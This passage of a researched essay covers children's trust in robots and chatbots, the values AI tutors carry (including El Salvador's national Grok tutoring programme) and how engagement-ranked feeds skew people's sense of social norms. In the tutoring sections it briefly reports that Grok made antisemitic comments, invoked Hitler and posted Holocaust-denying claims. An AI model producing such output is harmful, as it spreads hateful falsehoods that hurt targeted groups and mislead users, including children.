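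A robot's mistakes may reduce children's trust in it as a source of facts more than their interest in it as a companion. Stower and colleagues found that children thought the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, was doing things on purpose. The children also tended to prefer the robot socially, for example as a friend or someone to tell a secret to. So a child could stop believing a robot about the names of things and still care what it thinks of her.

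Scepticism doesn't steadily grow with age. For *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner who gave a run of right answers and then a run of wrong ones. The older children were less trusting than both the younger children and the adults, and the gap widened after the errors. The older children's wariness apparently doesn't last into adulthood, which matters for how readily adults defer to machines.

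### What children think machines can feel and know

Children might also take a machine's views on conduct more seriously if they think it has a mind. To see how this belief changes with age, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushed or insulted somebody called Drew. Depending on the group, Drew was another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. The children rated how much Drew could think (for example, remember and plan) and feel (for example, be afraid or hungry), from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot". The researchers repeated this with 156 adults. The average ratings were as follows.

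| Drew was | Children: thinking | Children: feeling | Adults: thinking | Adults: feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| A robot | 2.19 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.34 |
| A toy bear | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Children believed the robot could think roughly as well as the boy and had a fair amount of feeling. Adults believed it had some ability to think and almost no feeling. In another experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, belief in the robot's mind fell with age, and belief in its feelings fell fastest. Children who denied that it had feelings tended to think it was more acceptable to push or insult it.

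Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 children four tokens at a time to keep or give away. The amounts the children gave to a boy and a robot did not differ reliably. But some also gave tokens to a rock, so some of the younger children may have been pretending. The children chose in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous.

Children can credit a machine with a mind even if it has no face or body. Neuroscience News describes a study in which 127 children aged 4 to 11 watched short clips of Alexa and of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The children thought that Alexa, but not the Roomba, could think and could get upset if somebody was mean to it. They thought Alexa probably wouldn't feel a pinch.

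The experiment with 148 children measured belief in a robot's thinking by asking about self-control and telling right from wrong. Belief in these abilities fell more slowly with age than belief in hunger and fear. This matters for moral advice because older children may decide that a robot feels nothing but still credit it with some knowledge of right and wrong. The published analysis combines self-control with telling right from wrong, so this is only a possibility.

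These beliefs are not consistently linked to trust. Geng and colleagues found that beliefs about agency helped explain how much children trusted voice assistants and people, but not how much they trusted robots. Mao (2025), in *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots*, tested 107 Chinese children aged four to six. Children who better understood minds, whether human or artificial, were less inclined to trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. Mao calls this reluctance caution, though it led children to the wrong answer in that experiment.

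### From facts to right and wrong

Learning a word is a little like learning a norm, because a child who accepts "gobi" accepts that this is what people call the thing. But it matters little whether she says "gobi" or "danu", so trusting a machine about whether to tell on a friend is a much larger step than trusting it about a word.

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that children prefer to ask technology about pure facts, history and machines, but not about personal, emotional or moral matters. In one study it cites, children preferred moral advisers capable of emotion to those that were merely intelligent.

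Health questions fall in between, because they are partly factual and partly personal. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Their preference for a person depended heavily on who that person was. While 98% chose a doctor over a chatbot, only 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot, and the other 40% preferred the chatbot. Children recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but can't experience things or empathise.

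Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also ran an experiment that deals more closely with conduct. They showed 96 American children aged six to nine pictures of three robots that differed only in colour. The "Mind" robot could remember things and make choices, the "Heart" robot could feel love and knew what was nice and what was mean, and the "Body" robot could feel hunger and pain. Half of the children chose which robot to believe about the names of new objects. The other half imagined giving stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's donation to copy without knowing how much any robot had given.

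From the age of seven and a half, children believed the Mind robot over the Heart robot about names. On sharing, they showed no preference between the two, even though the Heart robot was the one that knew nice from mean. From eight and a half, they chose the Mind robot over the Body robot more often than chance, with no detectable difference between names and sharing. This is some evidence that when children think a robot is clever, they also trust it more on questions of conduct.

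This is weak evidence, though. The older children's preference for the Mind robot over the Body robot started at only about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody had told the children what each robot lacked, so they may have assumed that the Mind robot also knew nice from mean. Copying an unknown number of imaginary stickers is also very different from taking moral advice.

Children also have views about how robots should behave. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told Chinese preschoolers about people and robots who had followed or broken a rule, for example by queueing or pushing in. The children then saw a vehicle heading towards some of these characters, decided whether to divert it towards others, and rated how appropriate their decision was. In the study of conventions, 36 children gave similar ratings whether the characters were people or robots.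 In the study of moral behaviour, children thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved person than a badly behaved robot, but made no such distinction when the characters had behaved well.

Zeng and colleagues call the difference between conventions and morals suggestive because a direct comparison of the two studies was not statistically significant. If the difference holds up, preschoolers expect robots to follow conventions much as people do, and might find it natural to learn a convention from one. But the robots in this experiment were potential victims of an accident rather than sources of advice.

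### Sounding sure, and checking

A child who can't judge an answer may go by how sure the speaker sounds. *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (Shimek, 2026) describes research by Rachel Severson, Shailee Woodard and colleagues, which found that younger children preferred to learn facts from a confident person, even one who had been wrong before. By about eight, children were more discerning and took hesitation over a moral dilemma as a sign of careful thought. The speakers were people, but Severson sees an obvious application to chatbots. If the finding carries over, a chatbot that answers moral questions without hesitation would impress a five-year-old more than a ten-year-old.

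Children's own designs fit this pattern. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 built 119 chatbots and set how confident each should sound, from 1 to 3. The average was 2.68 in elementary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. The high-school students also put more weight on having the chatbot explain its limits. The three groups attended different programmes, so age may not explain these differences. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty, so tone does seem to matter to users.

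Ten of the 34 chatbots that middle-school pupils aged 10 to 13 made for fun were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil had built a chatbot of this kind and an ordinary one, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This makes some sense, since we might say the same of a trick coin that always lands heads. But it works only for somebody who knows what the chatbot is for, so a child who trusts a company's chatbot on these grounds would have to know what the company meant it to do.

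The chatbots often failed even by this standard. Ozturk and colleagues used an AI model to score the replies of 61 chatbots, and only 45% of messages fitted the purpose the pupils had written down. The pupils weren't entirely to blame, because the platform secretly inserted errors when instructions were vague. The result suggests that some pupils trusted their chatbots more than the designs deserved, but the researchers left a direct test of this to later work.

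Whether children say they trust an AI system is separate from whether they check what it tells them. *Does your robot know* (2021) describes a pilot in which one child said they didn't trust the robot, but also said "if the robot says so, it must be true".

*Do You Trust It... or Check It* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of whether children check what an AI tells them, though it is small and exploratory. Twelve children aged eight to ten played a biology game in which an AI assistant made a partly wrong suggestion. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence and five questioned it. All four children whose assistant spoke like a friendly partner questioned the suggestion, but groups of four are far too small to compare.

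These numbers are encouraging mainly as evidence of what children can do when someone invites them to question an assistant. In the game, children read a card with the relevant facts and formed their own view before the assistant spoke. The game then offered "question" and "seek evidence" as choices. A child asking a chatbot about homework has to think of checking the answer on her own.

### What a good record on facts is worth

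It is tempting to conclude that selective trust protects children from bad machines. It does protect them from the inaccurate robot in the standard experiment, which gets even a hairbrush wrong. A good chatbot hardly ever makes mistakes of that kind. If it is right on a share *a* of the questions to which a child already knows the answer, and its errors are independent, the chance that she catches at least one mistake in *n* such questions is

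P = 1 − aⁿ

A chatbot that is right 99% of the time has about a 4% chance of making at least one mistake in four questions, and about a 39% chance in 50. A child who judges it by its record will come to trust it, and that trust will be justified on most factual questions.

A child who sees that a machine gets facts right may then trust it about values too, even though its record on facts has little to do with them. Knowing the capital of Mongolia doesn't qualify anybody to say whether loyalty to a friend matters more than honesty. Some of the child's trust could still be deserved, because moral questions often depend on facts. Whether it is wrong to leave a classmate out of a game depends partly on how much it will hurt the classmate, and an adviser who knows a lot about children may well be better at judging that. But that knowledge wouldn't qualify the adviser to say how much the classmate's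 feelings should count against everybody else's fun.

Another reply is that children can test a machine's values much as they test its vocabulary. They know that hitting is wrong, and a child in the talking-doll experiment stared at Cayla when it approved of teasing. But today's chatbots usually pass such easy tests. This could make children more willing to believe them on questions where their families would disagree, such as whether to lie to spare somebody's feelings.

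There is little evidence so far that children who trust a machine on facts also come to trust it on values, and children say they prefer human advice on moral matters, which counts against the idea. That preference protects a child less when she is alone with a chatbot at bedtime and has nobody else to ask. A small change to the standard experiment would test whether trust spreads from facts to values. One robot would name familiar objects correctly and the other would get them wrong, and then they would disagree about whether it was all right to leave somebody out of a game. A second group of children would hear only one of the robots give its opinion, with no one to contradict it.

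## AI tutors and the values they carry into lessons

A child who judges machines by how often they get facts right has good reason to trust an AI tutor. It is right about almost everything she can check, her school has told her to use it, and she has no second machine to compare it with. If trust does spread from facts to values, tutoring is a likely place for it to happen. A tutor could also pass on norms through the way it runs a lesson, even if it never expresses a view.

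### What the form of a lesson teaches

Education researchers use the term *hidden curriculum* for what schooling teaches through the way it is run, such as what counts as effort, honesty, authority or a good question. Philip Jackson introduced the term in *Life in Classrooms* (1968), after watching American primary-school classes. He noticed that children spent much of the day waiting for a turn, for help or for the others to finish. They also had to get used to having their work judged in front of the class and to someone else deciding what they did next. Children needed to master all this to do well, though it was not on the timetable.

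Values are easier to find in a lesson's content than in its form. If a history book calls a rebellion a crime, a parent can point to the word and complain. Children can also learn from the form of a fractions course that speed matters more than understanding, but the course contains no such word for a parent to point to.

An AI tutor removes much of what Jackson described, since pupils don't have to wait or give wrong answers in front of classmates. But its design can also influence how they work. If it gives the full solution whenever pupils ask, they may conclude that this is a normal way to do homework. If it asks for their reasoning first, they may conclude that an answer without reasons is unfinished. A tutor that logs every mistake for the teacher may get pupils used to software monitoring their work. A pupil who adjusts to any of this has formed a habit. It becomes a norm only if she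 also expects her classmates to work the same way and thinks less of them if they don't.

A tutor's form also includes how much it seems like a person. Under official guidance in England, learning chatbots shouldn't call themselves "I", out of concern that children could form unhealthy relationships with them. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, doubt that the pronoun matters much. They discuss a study of adults in which saying "I" made no difference to how humanlike or trustworthy a chatbot seemed, but adding a voice made it seem more human.

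### How values get into a tutor

Values enter a tutor at four points, and different people control each of them. Imagine a fifteen-year-old in El Salvador who asks her tutor whether the peace accords of 1992 were a good thing. The accords ended a civil war that had lasted twelve years and killed about 75,000 people. Many histories treat them as the beginning of Salvadoran democracy, but in 2020 President Nayib Bukele called them a farce. (The pupil is invented, and so are the instructions her tutor receives.)

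The developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The text about the accords would include UN documents, newspaper reports, academic histories and speeches, much of it in English and written by people who have never lived in El Salvador. Nobody chose the mixture with this question in mind, but a view that appears often in the text is more likely to appear in the answer.

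In later training, the developer uses example answers and ratings from people or other models to reward some kinds of reply over others. The model might learn to present both sides, to start with what historians agree on, or to avoid opinions about living politicians. Each is a value judgement about how to handle disagreement, even though the person rating the replies may never have heard of the accords.

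The school, the ministry or the company selling the tutor then adds instructions, known as a system prompt, that the model receives before every conversation. Pupils don't normally see them. An instruction to respond with questions would turn the reply into something like "What did each side want from the accords?" An instruction to keep to the official textbook could remove either the president's own criticism or other people's criticism of the president.

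These instructions are the quickest thing to change. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok, among other things, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to PolitiFact. The order of events doesn't prove that the new wording was the whole cause. But if a few lines of text can have that effect on a public chatbot, whoever writes the instructions for a school tutor has a lot of influence over it.

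The curriculum determines whether the question of whether the accords were good comes up. If the unit covers the causes of the war and the exam tests dates, a tutor built for exam preparation will tend to steer the girl back to the dates. She may learn from this that the question doesn't belong in school.

A bland answer could therefore come from any of the four. The pupil can't tell which, and her teacher often can't either. With a textbook, they could at least both read the same text.

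### Measuring a model's leanings

Researchers usually measure a model's leanings by giving it a questionnaire written for people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with *N* answers in order, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the match between a model and a group is

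A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the average distance, in steps along the scale, that one set of answers would have to move to become the other. The overall score averages A over all questions. Suppose half of a group chooses "strongly agree" and half "agree" on a four-point scale, while the model always chooses "strongly agree". W is 0.5 and A is about 0.83. So a model can score quite well without ever expressing the view that half the group holds.

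Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of Americans with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained further on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and better-off Americans, and one of them expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. David Rozado found a similar pattern in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Models without the later training scored near the centre, though many of their answers made little sense. Rozado could also move a model to the left or right with a modest amount of extra training, so a developer could probably give a model a different leaning.

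Instructions can also change a model's cultural leanings, though not always. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. By default, all five answered like people from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three newer models to answer like someone from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases. In the remaining cases, a ministry that relied on this instruction would have seen no improvement.

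Few of these tests resemble teaching. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2025) came closer in *LLMs Are Biased Teachers*, where they had nine models write or choose explanations for pupils described by income, race, disability and other characteristics. Across more than 17,000 explanations, the models changed the difficulty of the same topic depending on the pupil's description. This bias is part of the hidden curriculum, because a pupil who always gets the easier explanation may learn what people expect of her without reading a biased sentence.

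Questionnaires can also give a misleading picture of a model's leanings. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed that models' answers to a popular political test changed when the researchers reworded the questions or let the models answer freely instead of picking an option. This matters for tutoring because pupils ask for explanations far more often than they ask a tutor to choose from fixed options. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the results are better evidence of how leanings arise than of which leanings any tutor has in late 2026.

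### Why a leaning is not an effect

Even a perfect measurement of a tutor's leaning wouldn't tell us how many pupils it influences. As a rough model, the share of pupils who change their minds is

s = a × v × c

where *a* is the share who ever ask about something on which the leaning matters, *v* is the share of those whose answers actually show it, and *c* is the share of those who are persuaded. If a fifth of pupils ask, half of them get a slanted answer and a tenth of those change their minds, the result is 1%. I made up all three numbers, and questionnaires given to models bear only on the second. In a country with a million pupils, though, 1% would be 10,000 people, all moved in the same direction.

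AI tutors might persuade only a very small share of pupils, because pupils also hear from parents, teachers and friends, and a maths tutor rarely discusses politics. That share could also grow over years of use. Changes to school textbooks have shifted pupils' political views, so an effect from tutors is plausible.

To measure a tutor's influence, researchers could give some classes a tutor that presents one account of a disputed event and others a tutor that presents two accounts, keeping everything else the same. A month later, with the tutor switched off, they could ask pupils what they think of the event and what they think of a classmate who disagrees with them. The second question matters more for norms, because a pupil can change her mind about the event without coming to believe that everybody ought to share her opinion.

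### El Salvador

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) and the government of El Salvador announced the largest plan for AI tutors so far, which they called the first nationwide AI education programme. They planned to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils over two years. The tutoring would follow the national curriculum and adapt to each pupil's pace, in villages as well as cities. President Bukele said the country could "leapfrog directly to the top" and offered it as a "testbed". xAI also expected to gain methods and datasets for guiding AI in classrooms elsewhere.

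Bukele's reforms of Salvadoran schools already included new rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on "inclusive language", according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025). Inclusive language in Spanish usually means gender-neutral forms such as "todes" for "everyone". A tutor that follows the ministry's rules would presumably have to avoid these forms, so pupils would meet one side of a dispute about language in every lesson, including maths, without anybody teaching it.

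Critics objected to both partners. NDTV's *El Salvador To Deploy Musk's Grok In Over 5,000 Public Schools* (2025) reports that Grok was under investigation in France over alleged Holocaust denial after it posted that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection rather than mass murder. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* describes worries about control, surveillance and ideological influence under a government with authoritarian tendencies. These objections call for conflicting remedies, because someone who distrusts xAI would want the ministry to have the final say over the tutor's instructions, while someone who distrusts Bukele would want to prevent that.

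Others object to a country being used as a test site. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) quotes a government official calling El Salvador "the World's AI Sandbox", and a doctors' union leader complaining about a health app that the country had again become a "testing lab". Parents could make the same complaint about Grok.

By late 2026, the programme had reached about a fifth of the planned schools, and Grok was only part of it. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) traces the wider reform to ten schools in 2024, well before the xAI deal, and gives a target of about 500,000 pupils. Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) reports that a pilot in 171 schools ran for a little over a year, so it must also have begun before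 the deal. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that the tools come from Grok, Kira Learning and a company called I Hate Flying Bugs. In August 2026, Musk wrote that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", but Martínez's *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026) notes that Bukele gave no details. It is therefore unclear how much of the tutoring Grok does.

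In March 2026, the World Bank (2026) approved a US$501 million loan to support the reform through a programme covering grades 2 to 11. Payments depend partly on progress in learning and partly on "effective use of technology", which gives the ministry a financial reason to make sure pupils use the tools. More than 1,000 schools were taking part by September, and Bukele wants every public school to join within 18 months, according to *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (El Salvador in English, 2026).

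The government's main evidence comes from PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test for 15-year-olds that individual schools can take. In June 2026, 1,198 pupils in the pilot schools took it, and Bukele announced that their scores were about the same as the German and Swedish averages in PISA 2022.

That would be an extraordinary gap within one country. *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (El Salvador in English, 2026) gives national scores of 385 in maths, 366 in reading and 346 in science. The maths and science figures are almost certainly swapped, because the country scored 343 in maths and 373 in science in 2022, and the same article reports gains of 3 points in maths and 12 in science. Germany's averages in 2022 were 475 in maths, 480 in reading and 492 in science. The pilot schools were thus more than 100 points ahead of El Salvador's national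 average in every subject, or about one standard deviation on PISA's scale. Tutoring by people, which is among the most effective things schools can offer, raised scores by an average of about 0.37 standard deviations in a review by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020).

A much more likely explanation for most of the gap is that the pilot schools were unusual to begin with. Bukele has said that they were not a representative sample. Carranza (2026) reports in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* that the government had picked schools with decent infrastructure, an internet connection and a willing community. Bukele also said that AI tutors alone could not explain the results, since the pilot included teacher training and other support. The World Bank likewise warned that the scores don't describe the whole school system. To learn what the tutors contributed, the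 government would have to compare pilot schools with similar schools that lacked tutors. The government could do this during the expansion, for instance by drawing lots to decide which schools join first.

Nobody appears to have asked the 1,198 pupils what they think about authority, honesty or the peace accords. El Salvador is exposing pupils to AI tutoring on a national scale, but its effect on their norms has so far not been measured.

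*As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) surveys many of the smaller or more cautious agreements that other governments have made. Microsoft is supplying AI tools to more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, and Kazakhstan is getting a version of ChatGPT for 165,000 educators. In Iceland's pilot, only teachers use the chatbots. Peru has an AI maths tutor and career coach in 85 public schools, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). Estonia did the most to shape the hidden curriculum. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make its service for Estonian schools ask pupils questions instead of giving them direct answers.

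### What pupils do with tutors

In general, there is little evidence on how AI affects pupils. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), started with more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 measured effects on pupils in American schools. Much of the research involved people over 18 or very short experiments, such as a single 20-minute session. AI tools usually improved pupils' work while pupils could use them, but results were mixed once pupils had to work without them. The causal studies had barely examined pupils' emotional and social development, where most norms would show up.

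Studies of AI tutors offer some evidence on effort, the clearest of which comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey either no tutor or one of two maths tutors built on GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other was instructed to give hints written with teachers' help and to withhold the answer. Marks in practice sessions rose by 48% with the ordinary tutor and by 127% with the hint-giving tutor. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17% lower than those who had had no tutor, while those who had used the hint-giving tutor scored about the same as the no-tutor group. Since both tutors used the same model, the difference between them must come from how they handled requests for help.

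A larger study in China followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12. When pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished 30% faster, but their exam results fell by 20%, according to *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026). Most of the loss was among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually quickly and got unusually high marks, presumably because AI was doing it for them. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other pupils lost little. AI use probably caused at least some of this large drop, even if pupils who hand over their homework might have slipped somewhat without it.

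People may also give up sooner after getting used to AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate results but left them less persistent and less successful once it was gone. Persistence is close to what teachers mean by a work ethic, though giving up sooner is not in itself a norm.

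How long pupils spend with a tutor matters too, and they often spend hardly any time with one. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies that Jing Liu, an education researcher at the University of Maryland, released together. In the first, 6,000 pupils at middle schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins during the 2025–26 school year. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study's sponsor equates this with about three months of learning. But nobody assigned pupils at random to use it more, so the keener ones might have done better anyway.

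Half the pupils using Goblins reached two problems a week, which is good for educational software. As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of pupils use such programs as much as the makers recommend. By the more usual standard of half an hour a week, Goblins did no better, with 6%. Pupils spend about 30 hours a week at school, so the other 94% spent less than a sixtieth of the school week on the tutor. At that level of use, it seems unlikely to rival teachers and classmates as a source of norms. Pupils may well spend more time with a general chatbot on their phones than with their school's tutor.

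In the second study, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades. The study's design is stronger than that of the Goblins study, although with only 30 professors, some of the difference between the groups could reflect who the professors were. The two results don't conflict, because the studies differed in the tools, the students' ages and how the tools were used. Teachers using Goblins chose the problems and could decide which pupils should do them.

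Teachers' habits may matter as much as pupils'. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which pupils felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI teaching assistant, and those with weaker teachers also did worse in final exams. Pupils may notice when a teacher stops making an effort and conclude that they needn't make one either, but the trial didn't establish why motivation fell.

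### The case for tutors as teachers of good habits

Brookings' *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026) concludes that, on the present course, the risks of generative AI to students outweigh the benefits. That may be true of AI as most students use it, but it doesn't mean that AI tutors must teach bad habits.

A well-designed AI tutor can do things that one teacher with 30 pupils can't. It can ask every child to explain her reasoning every time, and patiently explain the same step for the fifth time. Many pupils avoid asking for help because their classmates will hear. They can tell a private tutor that they are lost, which might teach them that asking is an ordinary part of learning. Goblins seems to have reached some of the pupils whom software usually misses, including those still learning English and those with disabilities. Liu suspects this was because they could talk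 aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in Spanish if they liked. Resembling the teacher also gives the tutor the teacher's authority, which is helpful in maths but more worrying in a discussion of politics.

Experimental evidence also suggests that AI can free up time for learning, at least over one task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn and write about a new topic, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the advantage was still there a week later. They did better partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

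Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya studied a tutor built around guiding questions and found, in *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, that even small design choices can change how students engage with the material. They add that discussion with other students offers other people's reasoning and a sense of being answerable to them, which AI doesn't. Norms depend on other people's expectations, so this may be the main limit on what a tutor can teach. It can get a pupil to give reasons, but her classmates have more influence over whether she sees giving reasons as something people like her do.

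Left to themselves, many students don't use AI to reason through problems, which is the use its defenders have in mind. FutureEd reports that records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, show students spending less time on each problem, when reasoning through it with AI should take them longer. A pupil whose school's AI tutor requires her to show her working can get the answer from another chatbot. Whether she does will depend partly on whether she thinks everyone else is doing it.

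## Recommender systems and the sense of what is normal

A pupil deciding whether to let a chatbot do her homework may want to know what her classmates do. She can't watch them working at home, but she can open TikTok, where a recommender system picks the videos. If several in a row show students joking about having chatbots write their essays, she may conclude that this is now normal, though nobody has argued for it. The videos in a feed can change her sense of how common something is (a descriptive norm), and the likes and comments displayed with them can change her sense of whether people approve (an injunctive norm).

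### How a small minority comes to look large

Suppose 5% of the people who post on a platform hold some view, everyone posts equally often, and the recommender shows posts expressing that view ten times as often as other posts. If *p* is the share of posters who hold the view and *k* is how many times as often their posts appear, the view's share of the feed is

f = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and k = 10, this gives 0.50 / 1.45, or about 34%. A user who assumes the feed is a representative sample will think the view is almost seven times as popular as it is. At k = 19, the view would fill half the feed. The user would badly overestimate how many people hold the view even if every post were sincere and accurate.

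Ranking is only one source of *k*. If people with the view post four times as often as others, and the recommender shows each of their posts two and a half times as often, *k* is again ten. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, removes the effect of ranking but not the difference in how often people post. Some of the studies below compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, so their baseline is not a fair sample of opinion either.

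A tenfold boost is far more than researchers have measured for broad kinds of political content. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that conservative posts made up 14.6% of American users' chronological feeds on X in 2023 and 17.1% of their algorithmic feeds, a *k* of about 1.2. Audits of TikTok suggest that narrower and more provocative material can get a much larger boost.

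### The engagement loop

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and shares. This can create a feedback loop. A post that provokes reactions is shown to more people, who also see how many likes it got. Both the author and these readers learn that such posts do well and write more of them, which gives the recommender more to promote.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter, found that engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an opposing group, compared with a chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. A ranked feed also makes social rewards, such as likes, easier to see. In the X data, the median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one.

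In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people to test whether users express more outrage after being rewarded for it with likes and shares. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger's forcible removal from a United Airlines plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares, that user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted.

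This is only a correlation, and a small one, but it held up when the researchers controlled for how much people tweeted, the likes their other tweets received, and days when the news made everybody angrier. Users with more politically extreme contacts also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, but this could be because angry people seek out extreme contacts.

Brady and colleagues placed 120 people in simulated Twitter networks, so that people's choice of network could not explain what they posted. Each person first scrolled through 12 tweets. Nine of the 12 expressed outrage in one group, and none did in the other. Everyone then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and the outraged tweets earned more likes on average. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, the group that had seen outrage favoured the outraged tweet by about five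 to one, while the other group favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Both groups chose outraged tweets more often as the 30 choices went on. A second experiment with another 120 people also found that they learned from both the 12 tweets and the likes.

Twelve tweets were enough for people to learn what a network expected. But the instructions told them to work out the network's preferences and collect as many likes as they could, so they had a strong reason to match it whatever their own views were. The result clearly demonstrates conformity, but it doesn't show whether anyone came to believe that outrage was right.

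People may overestimate anger even when a feed shows a representative mix of posts. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues) compared how outraged people said they were just after tweeting with how outraged others judged them to be from the tweets. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported.

*Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other*, Brady's later article in The Conversation, connects these findings. People pay special attention to prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information, which Brady and colleagues shorten to PRIME. The article explains why this bias is usually helpful. For example, noticing who breaks a moral rule helps a community keep cooperating. But a ranking system built for engagement exploits the bias whether or not the information is useful. Feeds fill with moral conflict,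 and prestige becomes a poor guide to success because people can fake it. Brady calls this mismatch "functional misalignment".

If this account is right, people with engagement-ranked feeds should overestimate how common angry posts are. They might also overestimate how much others approve of such posts. The evidence supports the first prediction much more strongly than the second.

### What users come to believe about other people

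*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts from the participants' own side, and participants then overestimated how normal such posts were. This overestimate statistically accounted for part of their greater intention to post similar material themselves. The researchers also tested a "bridging" algorithm, which favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. It reduced the number of moral and emotional posts, but participants then underestimated how common some of them were. People seem to judge what is normal largely by what their feed shows, whether it shows too much of something or too little.

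Brady and other colleagues tested this on a real platform. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers could randomly assign 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), moral outrage and political content increased most in the engagement feed, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. Users with the engagement feed also came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party.

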